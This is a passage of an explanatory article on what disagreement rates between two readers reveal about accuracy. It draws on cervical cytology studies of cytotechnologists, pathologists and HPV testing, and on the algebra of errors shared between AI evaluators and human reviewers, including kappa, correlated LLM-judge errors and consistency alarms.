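An HPV test is an attractive alternative to a biopsy because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of how cells look. *HPV detection rate in discordant Pap tests between cytotechnologists and pathologists* (Chhieng, Bakdounes and colleagues, 2009) reports HPV results for slides from 2006 that pathologists had moved into the uncertain atypical category, ASC. Of the slides downgraded to ASC, 71% were positive for high-risk HPV, about the same as for LSIL. Of those upgraded to ASC, 40% were positive, about the same as for other ASC slides.

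As a group, the downgraded slides fit the cytotechnologists' verdict better, and the upgraded slides fit the pathologists'. The finding on upgrades conflicts with that of Stelow and colleagues. One possible reason is that the two tests err in different directions. Biopsies miss lesions, which favours the less serious verdict, while many women have an HPV infection without a lesion, so a positive HPV test can support the more serious verdict even when there is no lesion. The two studies also covered different mixtures of categories.

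HPV results are too imprecise to settle a disagreement about a single slide. Blatt (2015) examined women who had a biopsy within a year of having both an HPV test and a Pap test. The HPV test was positive in 94% of cases with CIN 3 or worse, but also in about three-quarters of cases without it. A positive HPV test is a common reason for a biopsy, so these women were probably more likely than most to test positive, and the test would look more specific in the general population. But it was also negative in 98 of 526 cervical cancers (18.6%), which is still a concern.

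Laboratories rarely use HPV testing to decide who is right. In the survey by Clary and colleagues, only one of 510 laboratories named it as the most common way of resolving a disagreement of two or more steps.

### Asking other pathologists

Most disputed slides never get a biopsy, so laboratories often ask colleagues to review them instead. Such reviews can look very favourable to the pathologist. *Discordance Between Cytologist and Cytopathologist Diagnosis in Glandular Lesions on Cervical Cytology* (2024) covered 296 cases from a large academic centre in which the cytotechnologist had reported atypical glandular cells. In 121 of them (41%), the pathologist's diagnosis differed enough to change the patient's care, and nearly all of these were downgrades to negative. When three of the study's authors reviewed the slides, they agreed with the pathologist in 294 of the 296 cases.

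The plan was to review only the 121 slides with major disagreements, so it isn't clear why the result covers all 296. This makes little difference, because even if both exceptions were among the 121, the reviewers would have agreed with the pathologist on 98% of them. Their agreement is good evidence that other pathologists at the centre would have made the same calls, but it doesn't show that those calls were correct. The study suggests that cytotechnologists and pathologists may have different thresholds for calling glandular cells atypical. If the pathologists' shared threshold were too high, they would still agree with each other while missing the same lesions.

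If the three reviewers knew the pathologist's verdict, that alone could have raised their agreement with it. Crothers (2013) recommends mixing the slides at random and hiding the original results until the review is over. Blind reviews can give very different results. In ALTS, a large American trial on how to manage mildly abnormal Pap tests, three expert pathologists re-read 1,473 slides that other pathologists had called ASC-US. According to The Hospitalist, at least two of the three experts chose ASC-US again for only 633 slides, or 43%, and most of the others were downgraded to normal. ASC-US is an especially vague category, so 99% agreement isn't realistic, but the experts' low agreement with competent colleagues shows that a single pathologist's verdict can settle little in this category.

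Pathologists may also disagree about why a cytology result and a tissue result differ. *Use of a new method in reaching consensus* (2006) reports "very poor agreement" among pathologists who had to decide the cause, and presents a new procedure to address the problem.

A second reader can be accurate enough to serve as the reference, however. In *Improved cytodiagnostics and quality of patient care through double reading*, an expert in cytology re-read selected specimens that another pathologist had already diagnosed. They disagreed on 87 specimens, of which 22 had usable tissue from the same site. The tissue supported the expert in 21 of the 22. With so few cases, the expert's true success rate could be as low as about 78%, still far better than that of the pathologists in Stelow's laboratory. The one exception was a mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lungs, which both readers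 had missed.

That comparison was between an expert and other pathologists, so it doesn't show that pathologists in general read Pap slides better than cytotechnologists. It does show that a laboratory can use outcomes to check whether a reviewer reads slides better, rather than infer it from a job title.

### The same screener with a different reviewer

Even if pathologists were right more often than cytotechnologists on average, a cytotechnologist's disagreement rate would depend on which pathologist reviewed the slides. Raab, Condel and colleagues (2002), in *Papanicolaou tests diagnosed as atypical by a cytotechnologist and downgraded to benign*, compared seven pathologists. One downgraded 4.8% of ASC-US slides to benign, and another downgraded 43.7%.

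Differences like these between pathologists can outweigh differences between cytotechnologists. Suppose two cytotechnologists refer ASC-US slides of the same quality, and pathologist A downgrades 5% of them while pathologist B downgrades 44%. If A reviews 80% of the first cytotechnologist's slides and B reviews the rest, the expected downgrade rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 44% = 12.8%. If the second cytotechnologist's slides have the reverse split, the expected rate is 36.2%. The second cytotechnologist would seem to overcall almost three times as often because of the pathologists' rota.

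Raab and colleagues also found that 11.0% of the ASC-US slides that pathologists had downgraded had a low-grade or high-grade lesion on follow-up. They considered this similar to the 7.9% for slides diagnosed as repair, a benign change, so the downgrades as a whole seem to have been reasonable. But the share with a lesion on follow-up differed significantly between pathologists, so a downgrade was less reassuring from some pathologists than from others.

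A reader who calls a healthy woman's slide ASC-US can be right to be unsure about it. Follow-up can show whether ASC-US slides as a group carried more risk than negative ones, but often can't show which verdict was correct for a particular slide. The 11.0% is therefore not an error rate for the pathologists, nor is the remaining 89% one for the cytotechnologists.

Some of the spread between Raab's seven pathologists could have come from differences in the slides they received. Thrall, Pambuccian and colleagues (2008), in *Impact of the more restrictive definition of atypical squamous cells*, avoided this problem by giving the same 535 ASC-US slides to three pathologists and a cytotechnologist. All four applied the stricter definition of ASC-US that the Bethesda System had introduced in 2001. Individual readers downgraded between 29% and 42% of the slides to negative. This range is much narrower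 than the one Raab and colleagues found, but it comes entirely from differences between the readers, since the slides were identical.

The four readers downgraded 169 slides by consensus. Over five years, 5% of the cases they downgraded turned out to have CIN 2 or 3, compared with 10% of the rest. The downgraded slides were lower-risk overall, but each reader downgraded slides from between 5 and 10 women who had CIN 2 or 3.

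HPV results show a similar inconsistency within a single laboratory. Geisinger, Vrbin and colleagues (2007), in *Interobserver Variability in Human Papillomavirus Test Results in Cervicovaginal Cytologic Specimens*, followed five pathologists for two years. Among ASC-US cases that had an HPV test, 38% of one pathologist's were positive (23 of 61), compared with 67% of another's (28 of 42). The numbers were small, and the overall variation among the pathologists fell just short of statistical significance, although the differences in high-risk HPV were significant.

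### What a laboratory can still learn from the rate

The disagreement rate depends on both readers, so a laboratory could use it to check its pathologists as well as its cytotechnologists. But in the survey by Goyal and colleagues, 62.5% of 389 laboratories monitored pathologists by a different measure, evaluating cases in which the cytology and the tissue differed significantly. Many laboratories therefore judge pathologists against the tissue diagnosis but cytotechnologists against the pathologist's reading. Clary and colleagues found a similar imbalance, with 76.5% of laboratories tracking each cytotechnologist's ASC-US rate but only 40.7% tracking each pathologist's.

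Stelow and colleagues recommend using disagreement records to evaluate both cytotechnologists and pathologists, and telling both what the tissue showed. This is a good use of data that laboratories already have. If one pathologist downgrades 44% of ASC-US slides and the others downgrade about 15% from the same cytotechnologists, the laboratory should check that pathologist's threshold before criticising the screening.

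A laboratory can also still use the rate to compare cytotechnologists, provided that they share a reviewer or the laboratory allows for who reviewed each person's slides. In the example with pathologists A and B, a downgrade rate of 25% would be about twice the expected rate for the first cytotechnologist and well below it for the second. *A quality control study on cytotechnologist-cytopathologist concordance* (Bongiovanni, 2009) describes a simpler arrangement, in which nine cytotechnologists all referred slides to one pathologist. With one reviewer, a cytotechnologist whose rate stands out probably does read differently from the others, but the laboratory needs biopsies, HPV results or a blind review to find out whether that person reads worse.

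Individual disagreements are useful even before anyone knows who was right. If one reader calls a slide negative and the other calls it HSIL, at least one of them has made a serious mistake. The 795 disagreements in Stelow's laboratory came to about 15 a week, few enough for the two readers to review each slide together and return to it if a biopsy result arrived.

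## What a disagreement rate says about accuracy

A laboratory or a software company can calculate a disagreement rate without knowing which verdicts are correct. It usually wants to know an error rate, and a little algebra shows how much it can infer about the error rate from the disagreement rate.

### From disagreement to error

Suppose an AI evaluator and a human reviewer each pass or fail the same items, and every item has a correct verdict, even if nobody knows it. Let a be the share of items the AI gets wrong, h the share the human gets wrong, and b the share both get wrong. With only two possible verdicts, two readers who are both wrong have given the same verdict, so they agree. They disagree exactly when one of them alone is wrong. The AI alone is wrong on a − b of the items and the human alone on h − b, so the disagreement rate d is:

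d = (a − b) + (h − b) = a + h − 2b

*Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020), a paper on combining the votes of several models, rearranges the same relation to show that the share of items two models both get wrong equals their average error rate minus half their disagreement rate. This form is useful because measuring disagreement doesn't require known answers.

The difficulty is that one measured figure has to stand for three unknown ones. Imagine 100 items, of which both readers fail 10 and both pass 84. The AI alone fails 3, and the human alone fails another 3. The disagreement rate is 6%, and each row of this table is consistent with it:

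| AI error (a) | Human error (h) | Both wrong (b) | a + h − 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 0% | 6% |
| 5% | 3% | 1% | 6% |
| 9% | 9% | 6% | 6% |

The company's records look the same in all three rows. In the first, the AI is much more accurate than the human, who is wrong on five of the six disputed items. In the second, the AI is less accurate than the human, and one of the 94 verdicts they agree on is wrong. In the last, the two are equally inaccurate, and six of the verdicts they agree on are wrong.

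The rate does set limits, however. The share both get wrong can't be less than zero or more than the smaller of a and h. The disagreement rate is therefore at most a + h, and at least the difference between a and h. Solving for the AI's error rate gives:

|d − h| ≤ a ≤ d + h

If a separate audit shows that the reviewer errs on 3% of items, a disagreement rate of 6% means that the AI errs on between 3% and 9%. If the reviewer never errs, the disagreement rate equals the AI's error rate. A laboratory that counts every disagreement as the cytotechnologist's mistake assumes that its pathologists never err.

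Even if nobody has audited the reviewer, the two readers' error rates, a and h, must add up to at least the disagreement rate d, so at least one reader is wrong on d/2 or more of the items. If they disagree on 6% of items, at least one of them is wrong on at least 3%. These limits also hold for verdicts with more than two categories, such as the Bethesda categories, but the exact formula does not, because two readers can then both be wrong and still disagree.

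Assuming that the two readers' errors are independent, which means that b = a × h, narrows the range. But if the errors overlap more than this, the assumption understates the AI's error rate. In the example with a 3% human error rate, it gives an AI error rate of (0.06 − 0.03) / (1 − 2 × 0.03), or 3.2%, which is close to the lowest value the figures allow. Rearranging the formula gives a = d − h + 2b, so for the same d and h, each percentage point of shared error adds two points to the AI's error rate.

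If the company found the correct verdict for every disputed item, it could calculate a − b and h − b. The difference between these is a − h, which shows which reader was more accurate and by how much. The company would still not know how accurate either reader was, because their shared errors are all among the items on which they agreed.

### Errors that both readers make

Shared errors are dangerous because they lower the disagreement rate and look like confirmation. When only one reader makes a mistake, it produces a disagreement that someone can look into.

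*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* illustrates how many errors a disagreement rate can fail to detect. An AI read the mammograms first and a person second. In 1,760 readings, the second reader missed 45 cancers, 32 of which the AI had also missed. Comparing the two readers' verdicts could have flagged only the other 13.

Shared errors arise partly because some cases are hard for everybody. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same software. In a million tests of each version, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. The paper also notes that in mammography, the lesions that radiologists find difficult are difficult for AI too.

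Training can produce shared errors too. In an invented example, a team of reviewers misunderstands a rule and so gets the same 4% of items wrong every time. Each reviewer also makes random slips on another 2%. An AI trained on the team's past verdicts learns the misunderstanding, but the random slips mostly cancel out in training, and the AI makes mistakes of its own on only 1% of items. The AI's error rate is then 5% and each reviewer's is 6%. If the AI's own mistakes never coincide with a reviewer's slips, b is 4% and the disagreement rate is 5% + 6% − 8% = 3%.

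The company now discovers the misunderstanding and corrects it in the AI but not in the reviewers. The AI's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, but the disagreement rate rises from 3% to 7% because the AI and the reviewers no longer share any errors. Anyone watching only the disagreement rate would conclude that the correction had made the AI worse.

Something similar can happen even when the labels don't come from the same people. Amoei and colleagues point out that a language model trained on medical writing may learn the rules of thumb that mislead doctors. *JABER* (2026), a paper on checking labels produced by people and AI together, adds that both can be swayed by features of the task such as the length of an answer, the order in which answers appear, or which model wrote them. If people and AI both prefer long answers, they can agree on a wrong answer because it is long.

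Measuring how much two readers' errors overlap requires establishing the correct verdict for the items they agree on as well as those they dispute. Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals do this before they adopt a language model as a second reader. In their worked example, a hospital checks 1,000 cases and finds that the clinician alone was wrong on 8.0%, the model alone on 6.0%, and both on 1.5%. The disagreement rate is therefore 14%. The clinician's total error rate is 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 0.71% of cases, about half the observed 1.5%.

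Such an audit needs many cases because shared errors are rare. Disagreement doesn't reveal these errors, and measuring them takes far more work than measuring disagreement. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a pair whose shared errors exceed, for example, 1.2 times the number expected from independent readers. At the error rates in their example, a pair with independent errors would pass this test in only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases and 60% of audits of 20,000.

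Using a second AI system as the checker would save money, but AI systems share many of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known answers. The models come from three different companies, and each was right on 91–93% of the pairs. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

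Correlated errors can greatly lower a disagreement rate. If two judges each err on 8% of pairs and their errors are independent, both err on 0.6% and they disagree on 14.7%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both err on 4.8% and they disagree on only 6.5%. The judges look much more reliable in the second case, though each still errs on 8% of pairs.

Hossain and colleagues could not identify why the leading models' errors were correlated. Adjusting for the difficulty of each pair, as measured by weaker models, left the correlation almost unchanged. The leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the weaker models, so a weaker model may be a more useful checker than a second leading model, although it will also raise many false alarms.

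Evaluators with different designs can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language-model judges with Jev, a model that gives a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. When Jev was wrong and most confident, the language models repeated its mistake in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent.

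When a verdict has more than two options, two readers can be wrong in different ways, so disagreement should reveal some cases where both are wrong. It reveals fewer of them when readers tend to make the same mistake, as language models do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choices. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

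People and AI don't always share their errors to this extent. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested 136 people and four AI models on photographs of the kind used as evidence in civil disputes, some of them AI-generated. The models' errors were strongly correlated with each other but largely uncorrelated with people's, so a person is a better check on such a model than another model would be. But even independent readers share many errors when both are bad at the task. On images from one of the best generators, people were right 48.5% of the time and the models detected 5.9% of the fakes on average. If their errors were independent, a person and a model would both accept the same fake as genuine about half the time.

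### When the cases change but the readers don't

Even if the AI's and the human's errors are independent, the disagreement rate depends on the base rate of defects or disease. Suppose the AI has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%, the human has 90% and 98%, and their errors are independent once we know whether an item is defective.

The AI and the human disagree on a defective item if the AI catches the defect and the human misses it (0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08) or the reverse (0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18), so they disagree on 26% of defective items. They disagree on a sound item if exactly one of them raises a false alarm, which happens on 4.88% of sound items (0.97 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.98 = 0.0488). The overall disagreement rate is the average of these two rates, weighted by the share of each kind of item. The table also shows kappa.

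| Base rate | AI error | Human error | Disagreement rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.3% | 2.2% | 5.3% | 0.33 |
| 10% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 7.0% | 0.64 |
| 50% | 11.5% | 6.0% | 15.4% | 0.69 |

When the base rate of defects rises from 2% to 10%, the disagreement rate rises from 5.3% to 7.0%. Both readers make more errors because there are more defects, and both are worse at spotting defects than at passing sound items. But neither has become worse at either task, so retraining the AI or replacing the reviewer would not address the cause of the increase.

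A real failure can change the disagreement rate less than this. Suppose the base rate stays at 2% and the AI stops catching defects, so that its sensitivity drops from 80% to zero while its specificity stays at 97%. The disagreement rate rises only to 6.6%, because with so few defects it mostly measures false alarms. A company that investigated whenever the rate reached 7% would miss this failure but would investigate a sound evaluator that had received a different batch of items.

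If people review only flagged items, as pathologists mostly do, the disagreement rate instead falls as the base rate rises. At a base rate of 2%, most flagged items are false alarms, and the reviewer disagrees with 67% of the flags. At 10%, more of the flags are correct and the reviewer disagrees with only 32%, so the first reader seems to have improved greatly.

Cytology laboratories go through a change of this kind when they adopt primary HPV testing, because they then examine cells mainly from women who have already tested positive. The College of American Pathologists had to allow for this when it updated its national benchmarks for how often laboratories use each Bethesda category. Henry and Roberson (2023), in *Impact of primary HPV testing on cytology lab statistical analysis*, report that only 22 laboratories in the College's survey (9.6%) screened slides from primary HPV testing.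 Slides from HPV-positive women contain more LSIL and HSIL than slides from women in general, so the College left out the two laboratories that got more than a quarter of their slides this way. It also added a warning to its checklist that the benchmarks may not suit laboratories that do a lot of primary HPV testing.

Henry and Roberson recommend that laboratories leave these slides out when they compare themselves with the benchmarks. But 46.8% of respondents said they included the results in their overall statistics, and 27.7% were unsure. A laboratory that doesn't know which women's slides its statistics include can't tell whether a change in those statistics reflects a change in its patients or in its staff.

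Case mix can change a lot. *A real-world, cross-sectional, and longitudinal study on high-risk human papillomavirus genotype distribution* reports that in Dongguan, China, 5.5% of Pap results were abnormal in 2015–2017, 36.0% in 2020–2022 and 6.9% in 2023. In the middle period, 16,762 women had an HPV test but only 1,053 had cytology. About 7% of the women tested for HPV, or nearly 1,200, had a high-risk type, so the cytology may have been done mostly on them. The study suggests that the small number of women who had cytology during the pandemic may explain the jump. If the true base rate rose from 5.5% to 36%, the two readers in the table would disagree on 12.5% of all cases instead of 6.0%.

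The ASC:SIL ratio of uncertain verdicts to definite lesions was meant to account for such differences. *Evaluation of the Oncogenic Human Papillomavirus DNA Test with Liquid-Based Cytology* explains that a laboratory with more high-risk patients should see more of both, so the ratio should depend less on who the patients are. Primary HPV testing lowers the ratio, because many women with uncertain cells test negative for HPV and never reach cytology, while most women with definite lesions do. If a laboratory used to report 60 uncertain results and 30 lesions, and HPV testing first removes half of the uncertain results and a tenth of the lesions, the ratio drops from 2.0 to 1.1. Some authors treat a ratio below 1.5 as a possible sign of missed lesions, but in this example it falls only because different women reach cytology.

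The same problem arises with AI evaluators whenever the system they judge changes. If a company improves its chatbot, fewer of its answers will be faulty, and people will probably disagree less often with the evaluator that grades those answers, even if the evaluator is no better than before.

### Why kappa does not solve the problem

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it also depends on the base rate. In the table above, neither reader changes as the base rate goes from 2% to 10%, yet kappa nearly doubles and the disagreement rate over the same items rises. The usual interpretation of the increase in kappa, that the readers have come to agree much better, is therefore wrong, and so is the impression from the disagreement rate that they agree less.

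The chance term explains this. At a base rate of 2%, both readers pass about 95% of items, so they would agree on 92% by chance, which leaves little room to do better. Their actual agreement is 94.7%. At a base rate of 10%, chance agreement is only 81%.

*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* demonstrates this with two examiners who gave the same yes-or-no verdict on 53 of 60 eyes, an agreement of 88%. They agreed on "yes" for 52 eyes and "no" for one, and kappa was 0.18. In the article's second version of the example, they agree on "yes" for 27 eyes and "no" for 26. Agreement is still 88%, but kappa is 0.77. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the problem arises when one outcome is very common or when a reader strongly favours one verdict. Many AI evaluators work in these conditions because most of the items they see are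 sound.

An adjusted version of kappa fixes chance agreement at 50%, regardless of how often the readers give each verdict. For yes-or-no verdicts it equals 1 − 2d, where d is the disagreement rate, so it is only that rate on another scale. In the example it falls from 0.89 to 0.86 as the base rate rises, so it has the same weakness as the disagreement rate.

No version of kappa can detect shared errors, because all of them use only the readers' verdicts. Kappa for the 100 items at the start of this section is 0.73 whether the AI's error rate is 1%, 5% or 9%.

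### An alarm without an answer key

Two readers' verdicts can prove that at least one of them isn't accurate enough, even though the verdicts alone can't show how accurate either reader is. If the readers disagree on a fraction d of the items, at least one of them must be wrong on d/2 or more. Suppose a company requires both readers to be right on at least 95% of items, and they disagree on 12%. At least one has failed the requirement, because one must be wrong on 6% or more.

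*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) develops this idea into a general test. The user sets a minimum accuracy for each type of item, such as more than half of the defective items and more than half of the sound ones. For every possible number of defective items, from none to all, the test checks whether both readers could have met those minimums, given their verdicts. If no number allows both to pass, at least one reader has failed, whatever the correct answers are.

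Two readers check the same ten items, and each is required to be right on more than half of the defective items and more than half of the sound ones. The first reader flags two items and so catches at most two defective ones, which meets the requirement only if there are at most three defective items. The second reader flags seven and passes three, which meets the requirement only if there are at most five sound items. Those limits allow for at most eight items, but there are ten, so the readers can't both meet the requirement and the alarm is triggered.

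If the second reader had flagged five items instead, the counts would not have been alarming. If three items were defective and seven were sound, the first reader could have caught two of the three defective items, and the second could have caught all three and correctly passed five of the seven sound ones. The counts would therefore be consistent with the readers being good, but would not prove that either was.

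The simple form of the test needs only each reader's totals. A fuller form also uses how often each pair of verdicts occurred on the same item, which rules out more possibilities. With three or more readers, statistical models can estimate each reader's accuracy, but they need further assumptions.

Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, applied an earlier version to three language models that graded another model's answers to 281 arithmetic problems. Mistral Large marked 27 answers as incorrect, while GPT-4 Turbo marked 234. For Mistral Large to be right on more than half of the incorrect answers, there could be at most 53 of them. GPT-4 Turbo accepted only 47 answers, so for it to be right on more than half of the correct answers, there could be at most 93 of those. These limits add up to 146, but there were 281 answers, so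 at least one of the two graders failed to meet this standard.

The correct grades were known, and both graders had failed. Mistral Large caught only 26 of the 237 incorrect answers, and GPT-4 Turbo accepted 21 of the 44 correct ones, just under half. The two disagreed on 74% of the answers. The third grader, Claude Haiku, met the requirement and disagreed with GPT-4 Turbo on 41%, but that pair did not set off the alarm, even though GPT-4 Turbo had failed. The test is therefore far too insensitive to detect a drop of a few points in a reader's accuracy.

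*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) includes an example in which two graders judged whether model A or model B had given the better response, or called it a tie. One grader was GPT-4 and the other was the majority vote of the researchers who had built the benchmark. Over 25 comparisons, the researchers chose A 5 times, B 10 times and a tie 10 times, while GPT-4 chose A 4 times, B 18 times and a tie 3 times. The item-by-item counts show that the two graders disagreed on 9 comparisons.

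These totals should set off an alarm only if the required accuracy is above two-thirds. Corrada-Emmanuel mistakenly puts the threshold at 46%. If the correct answers were A for 6 comparisons, B for 15 and a tie for 4, both graders could have been right on at least two-thirds of each type, and the item-by-item counts allow this too.

In the corrected example, GPT-4 recognised only one of the seven ties in the human experts' majority verdicts, and the researchers chose A in only one of the four comparisons where the experts' majority did. Both graders were well below 50% on one type of item, but a correctly calculated test with a 50% requirement would not have detected a problem.

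When the alarm goes off, it doesn't identify which reader is at fault, though outside knowledge sometimes can. For example, if someone had known that at least half of the 281 arithmetic answers were wrong, they could have concluded that Mistral Large had failed without comparing it with another evaluator, because its 27 flags could have covered at most 19% of the wrong answers. The test also assumes that every item has a correct answer, which is doubtful where experts disagree about which response is better.

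The test's most serious limit, which all these measures share, is that it cannot detect mistakes that both readers make. Such mistakes produce matching verdicts, so a pair that always agrees gets the same result whether its verdicts are right or wrong. For the 100 items with a 6% disagreement rate, the test would not flag a problem even if six of the verdicts on which the readers agreed were wrong.

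## Which cases are reviewed and what the reviewer already knows

Two readers can disagree only about cases they have both read, so most lesions that a cytotechnologist overlooks never produce a disagreement. The pathologist also knows the cytotechnologist's opinion before forming their own. A disagreement rate can therefore be low because the second reader either never saw the cases with mistakes or followed the first reader's opinion.

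### Rechecking the negative slides

American laboratories reread at least 10% of their negative cases to look for missed lesions. According to the eCFR, a pathologist, a supervisor or an experienced cytotechnologist can do this rescreen. They must finish before the laboratory reports the result, so a lesion they find can still change the patient's report. Cytotechnologists should not know in advance which slides the laboratory will pick, since they might screen those more carefully.

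The laboratory must choose cases at random, but it must also include women who are more likely than average to develop cervical cancer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a laboratory has 10,000 negative slides, 1,000 of them from high-risk women, and that 3% of the high-risk slides and 0.4% of the others contain a missed lesion. A random rescreen of 1,000 slides would include about 7 missed lesions. A rescreen with 500 slides from high-risk women and 500 from the others would include about 17. Finding more of the missed lesions is much better for patients, but the miss rate in this second sample is 1.7%, while the true rate across all the negative slides is 0.66%. A laboratory that adds high-risk cases has to adjust for them when it estimates how often its staff miss lesions.

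A small sample can show very little. Suppose a cytotechnologist has missed a lesion on 0.5% of the slides they called negative, and a colleague rescreens 500 of those slides. On average, two or three of the 500 will contain a missed lesion, but the chance that none does is 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or 8%. A laboratory that finds nothing in 500 slides still can't rule out a miss rate of about 0.6%. The rescreener will also overlook some lesions, and if they find 80% of those present, the chance of finding nothing rises to 13%. At a sampling rate of 10%, 500 rescreens require 5,000 negative slides, which is at least ten weeks' work for one person at the federal maximum of 100 slides a day.

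*Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening programme, reports that by 1999 every laboratory in Wales and 96% of those in England rapidly reviewed all their negative slides. Rapid review, at 60 seconds a slide, was recommended over a full-speed rescreen of 10% of the slides because studies had found it just as good at preventing false negatives. Fully rescreening a tenth of the slides can find only about a tenth of the missed lesions, so rapid review finds more even if it catches just one missed lesion in five. It also takes about twice as long, if a full reading takes five minutes.

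Rereading a slide can't reveal a lesion whose cells never reached the slide. *Error Rates in Cervical Cytological Screening Tests* describes how the Christie Hospital in Manchester addressed this problem in the 1970s by retesting a sample of women three months after a negative result. If the hospital retested a tenth of the women with negative results and 12 were positive, it would estimate 120 missed cases among all the women with negative results. The method assumes that no lesion appears or heals within the three months, and the simplest version also ignores false positives on the retest.

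Laboratories can also start from known disease and review the patient's earlier slides. When a patient has HSIL or cancer, the federal rules require the laboratory to review any negative slides it still has from her previous five years. *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports*, an audit of the Polish screening programme, found that 613 of about three million tests in 2010–2013 were negative but followed by a diagnosis of invasive cervical cancer, or 2.1 for every 10,000 negative results. A random sample of 500 negative slides would have about a 10% chance of including one of these. Random rescreening is therefore a poor way to measure the most serious misses, while reviewing earlier slides finds them only after the disease has developed.

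### Weighting what the reviewers find

A company that has people check only the items its AI evaluator flags can't tell from those checks how often the evaluator wrongly passes an item. A laboratory without a rescreen has the same problem. Suppose an evaluator flags 500 of 10,000 items, and people review all 500 and a random 950 of the 9,500 it passed.

| | Items | Reviewed | Overturned | Estimated errors in the whole group |
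|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| Passed | 9,500 | 950 | 19 | 190 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,450 | 119 | 290 |

The reviewers overturned 119 of the 1,450 verdicts they saw, a raw disagreement rate of 8.2%. Flags are overrepresented in that sample, making up about a third of the reviewed items but only 5% of all items. Each reviewed pass represents ten passes, so the 19 overturned passes imply about 190 errors among the 9,500 passes. Adding the 100 overturned flags gives 290 errors in 10,000 items, a weighted rate of 2.9%.

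The raw rate changes whenever the company changes its sampling. If people reviewed 1,900 passes the next month and overturned 38, the raw rate would drop to 5.8%, but the weighted rate would still be 2.9%. Anyone following the raw rate would think the evaluator had improved.

The 190 missed defects matter most here, and a review of flags alone would never find them. If the reviewers are right, the evaluator caught 400 of the 590 defects, a sensitivity of 68%. This estimate is rough because each of the 19 overturned passes counts as ten missed defects. The 95% confidence interval for missed defects runs from about 115 to 295, which puts the sensitivity between about 58% and 78%.

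The company could find more errors with the same effort by reviewing more of the passes that are likely to be wrong, such as those on which the evaluator had low confidence. It would need to record each item's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly. It would also have to review at least some of the confident passes, because weighting can't account for errors among passes that nobody reviews.

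### What an HPV result does to a reading

A second reader's verdict depends partly on what they already know about the case. Rebolj, Mathews and Denton (2022) measured this in an English pilot, reported in *Cytology interpretation after a change to HPV testing in primary cervical screening*. The same staff in six laboratories read slides under two arrangements. For 931,539 women, they read the slide before anyone knew the HPV result. Another 403,269 women had an HPV test first, and the staff read slides only from those who tested positive, knowing the result.

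The researchers compared the share of women who went straight to colposcopy, which was 3.6% when staff didn't know the HPV result and 4.0% when they did. The comparison is reasonably fair because women with milder abnormalities needed a positive HPV test to go under both arrangements. After adjustment for age, deprivation and laboratory, the odds of referral were 16% higher when staff knew the result. The largest change was in the vaguest category, "borderline", where the odds were 35% higher. The odds of a low-grade result were 15% higher, and high-grade results hardly changed.

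The extra referrals seem to have been warranted. About four more women per 1,000 screened went to colposcopy, and about two more per 1,000 turned out to have CIN 2 or worse, a yield at least as good as that of referrals in general. Among women over 50, staff who knew the HPV result made fewer high-grade calls, and colposcopy confirmed 83% of those calls, compared with 71% when staff did not know the result. Rebolj and colleagues think the staff became better at telling real lesions from the effects of ageing. Some of the additional lesions would have been found a year later anyway, since laboratories that referred more women immediately referred fewer at the repeat test.

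The women were not allocated at random. Four of the six laboratories tended to report more abnormalities when staff knew the HPV result, but the effect was weaker in the other two, and the researchers found no satisfactory explanation for the difference. Even so, the pilot is good evidence that the same people will read slides differently when they have different information. If a cytotechnologist reads slides without the HPV results and a pathologist signs them out knowing the results were positive, the pathologist will probably upgrade more slides, even if the two are equally skilled. A laboratory comparing the two should record what each knew.

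### Following a displayed verdict

An HPV result is new evidence about the patient and can improve the pathologist's reading. The cytotechnologist's verdict is also evidence, but a pathologist who relies on it is no longer an independent check on the cytotechnologist.

Most recent experiments on this concern advice from AI, and researchers call excessive trust in such advice automation bias. People can also trust human advice too much. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Wrong advice made the readers less accurate whichever label it had. A pathologist who sees a colleague's ink dots and diagnosis may well be influenced in the same way.

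Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how seeing an AI's labels affects people's agreement with them. Their 410 online workers chose which themes from a list appeared in excerpts from community conversations, with five people for each excerpt. GPT-4 labelled the same excerpts. When workers didn't see GPT-4's labels, the majority chose 40% of the themes it had chosen. When other workers saw the labels first, the majority chose 81–87% of those themes, depending on how they were displayed.

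GPT-4's labels did not change, but the share of its suggestions that people rejected fell from 60% to less than 20%. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 calculated here by taking the human labels as correct, rose from 0.47 to 0.79. People working alone found one theme, about basing decisions on data, in 4 excerpts, while people who had seen the suggestions found it in 19.

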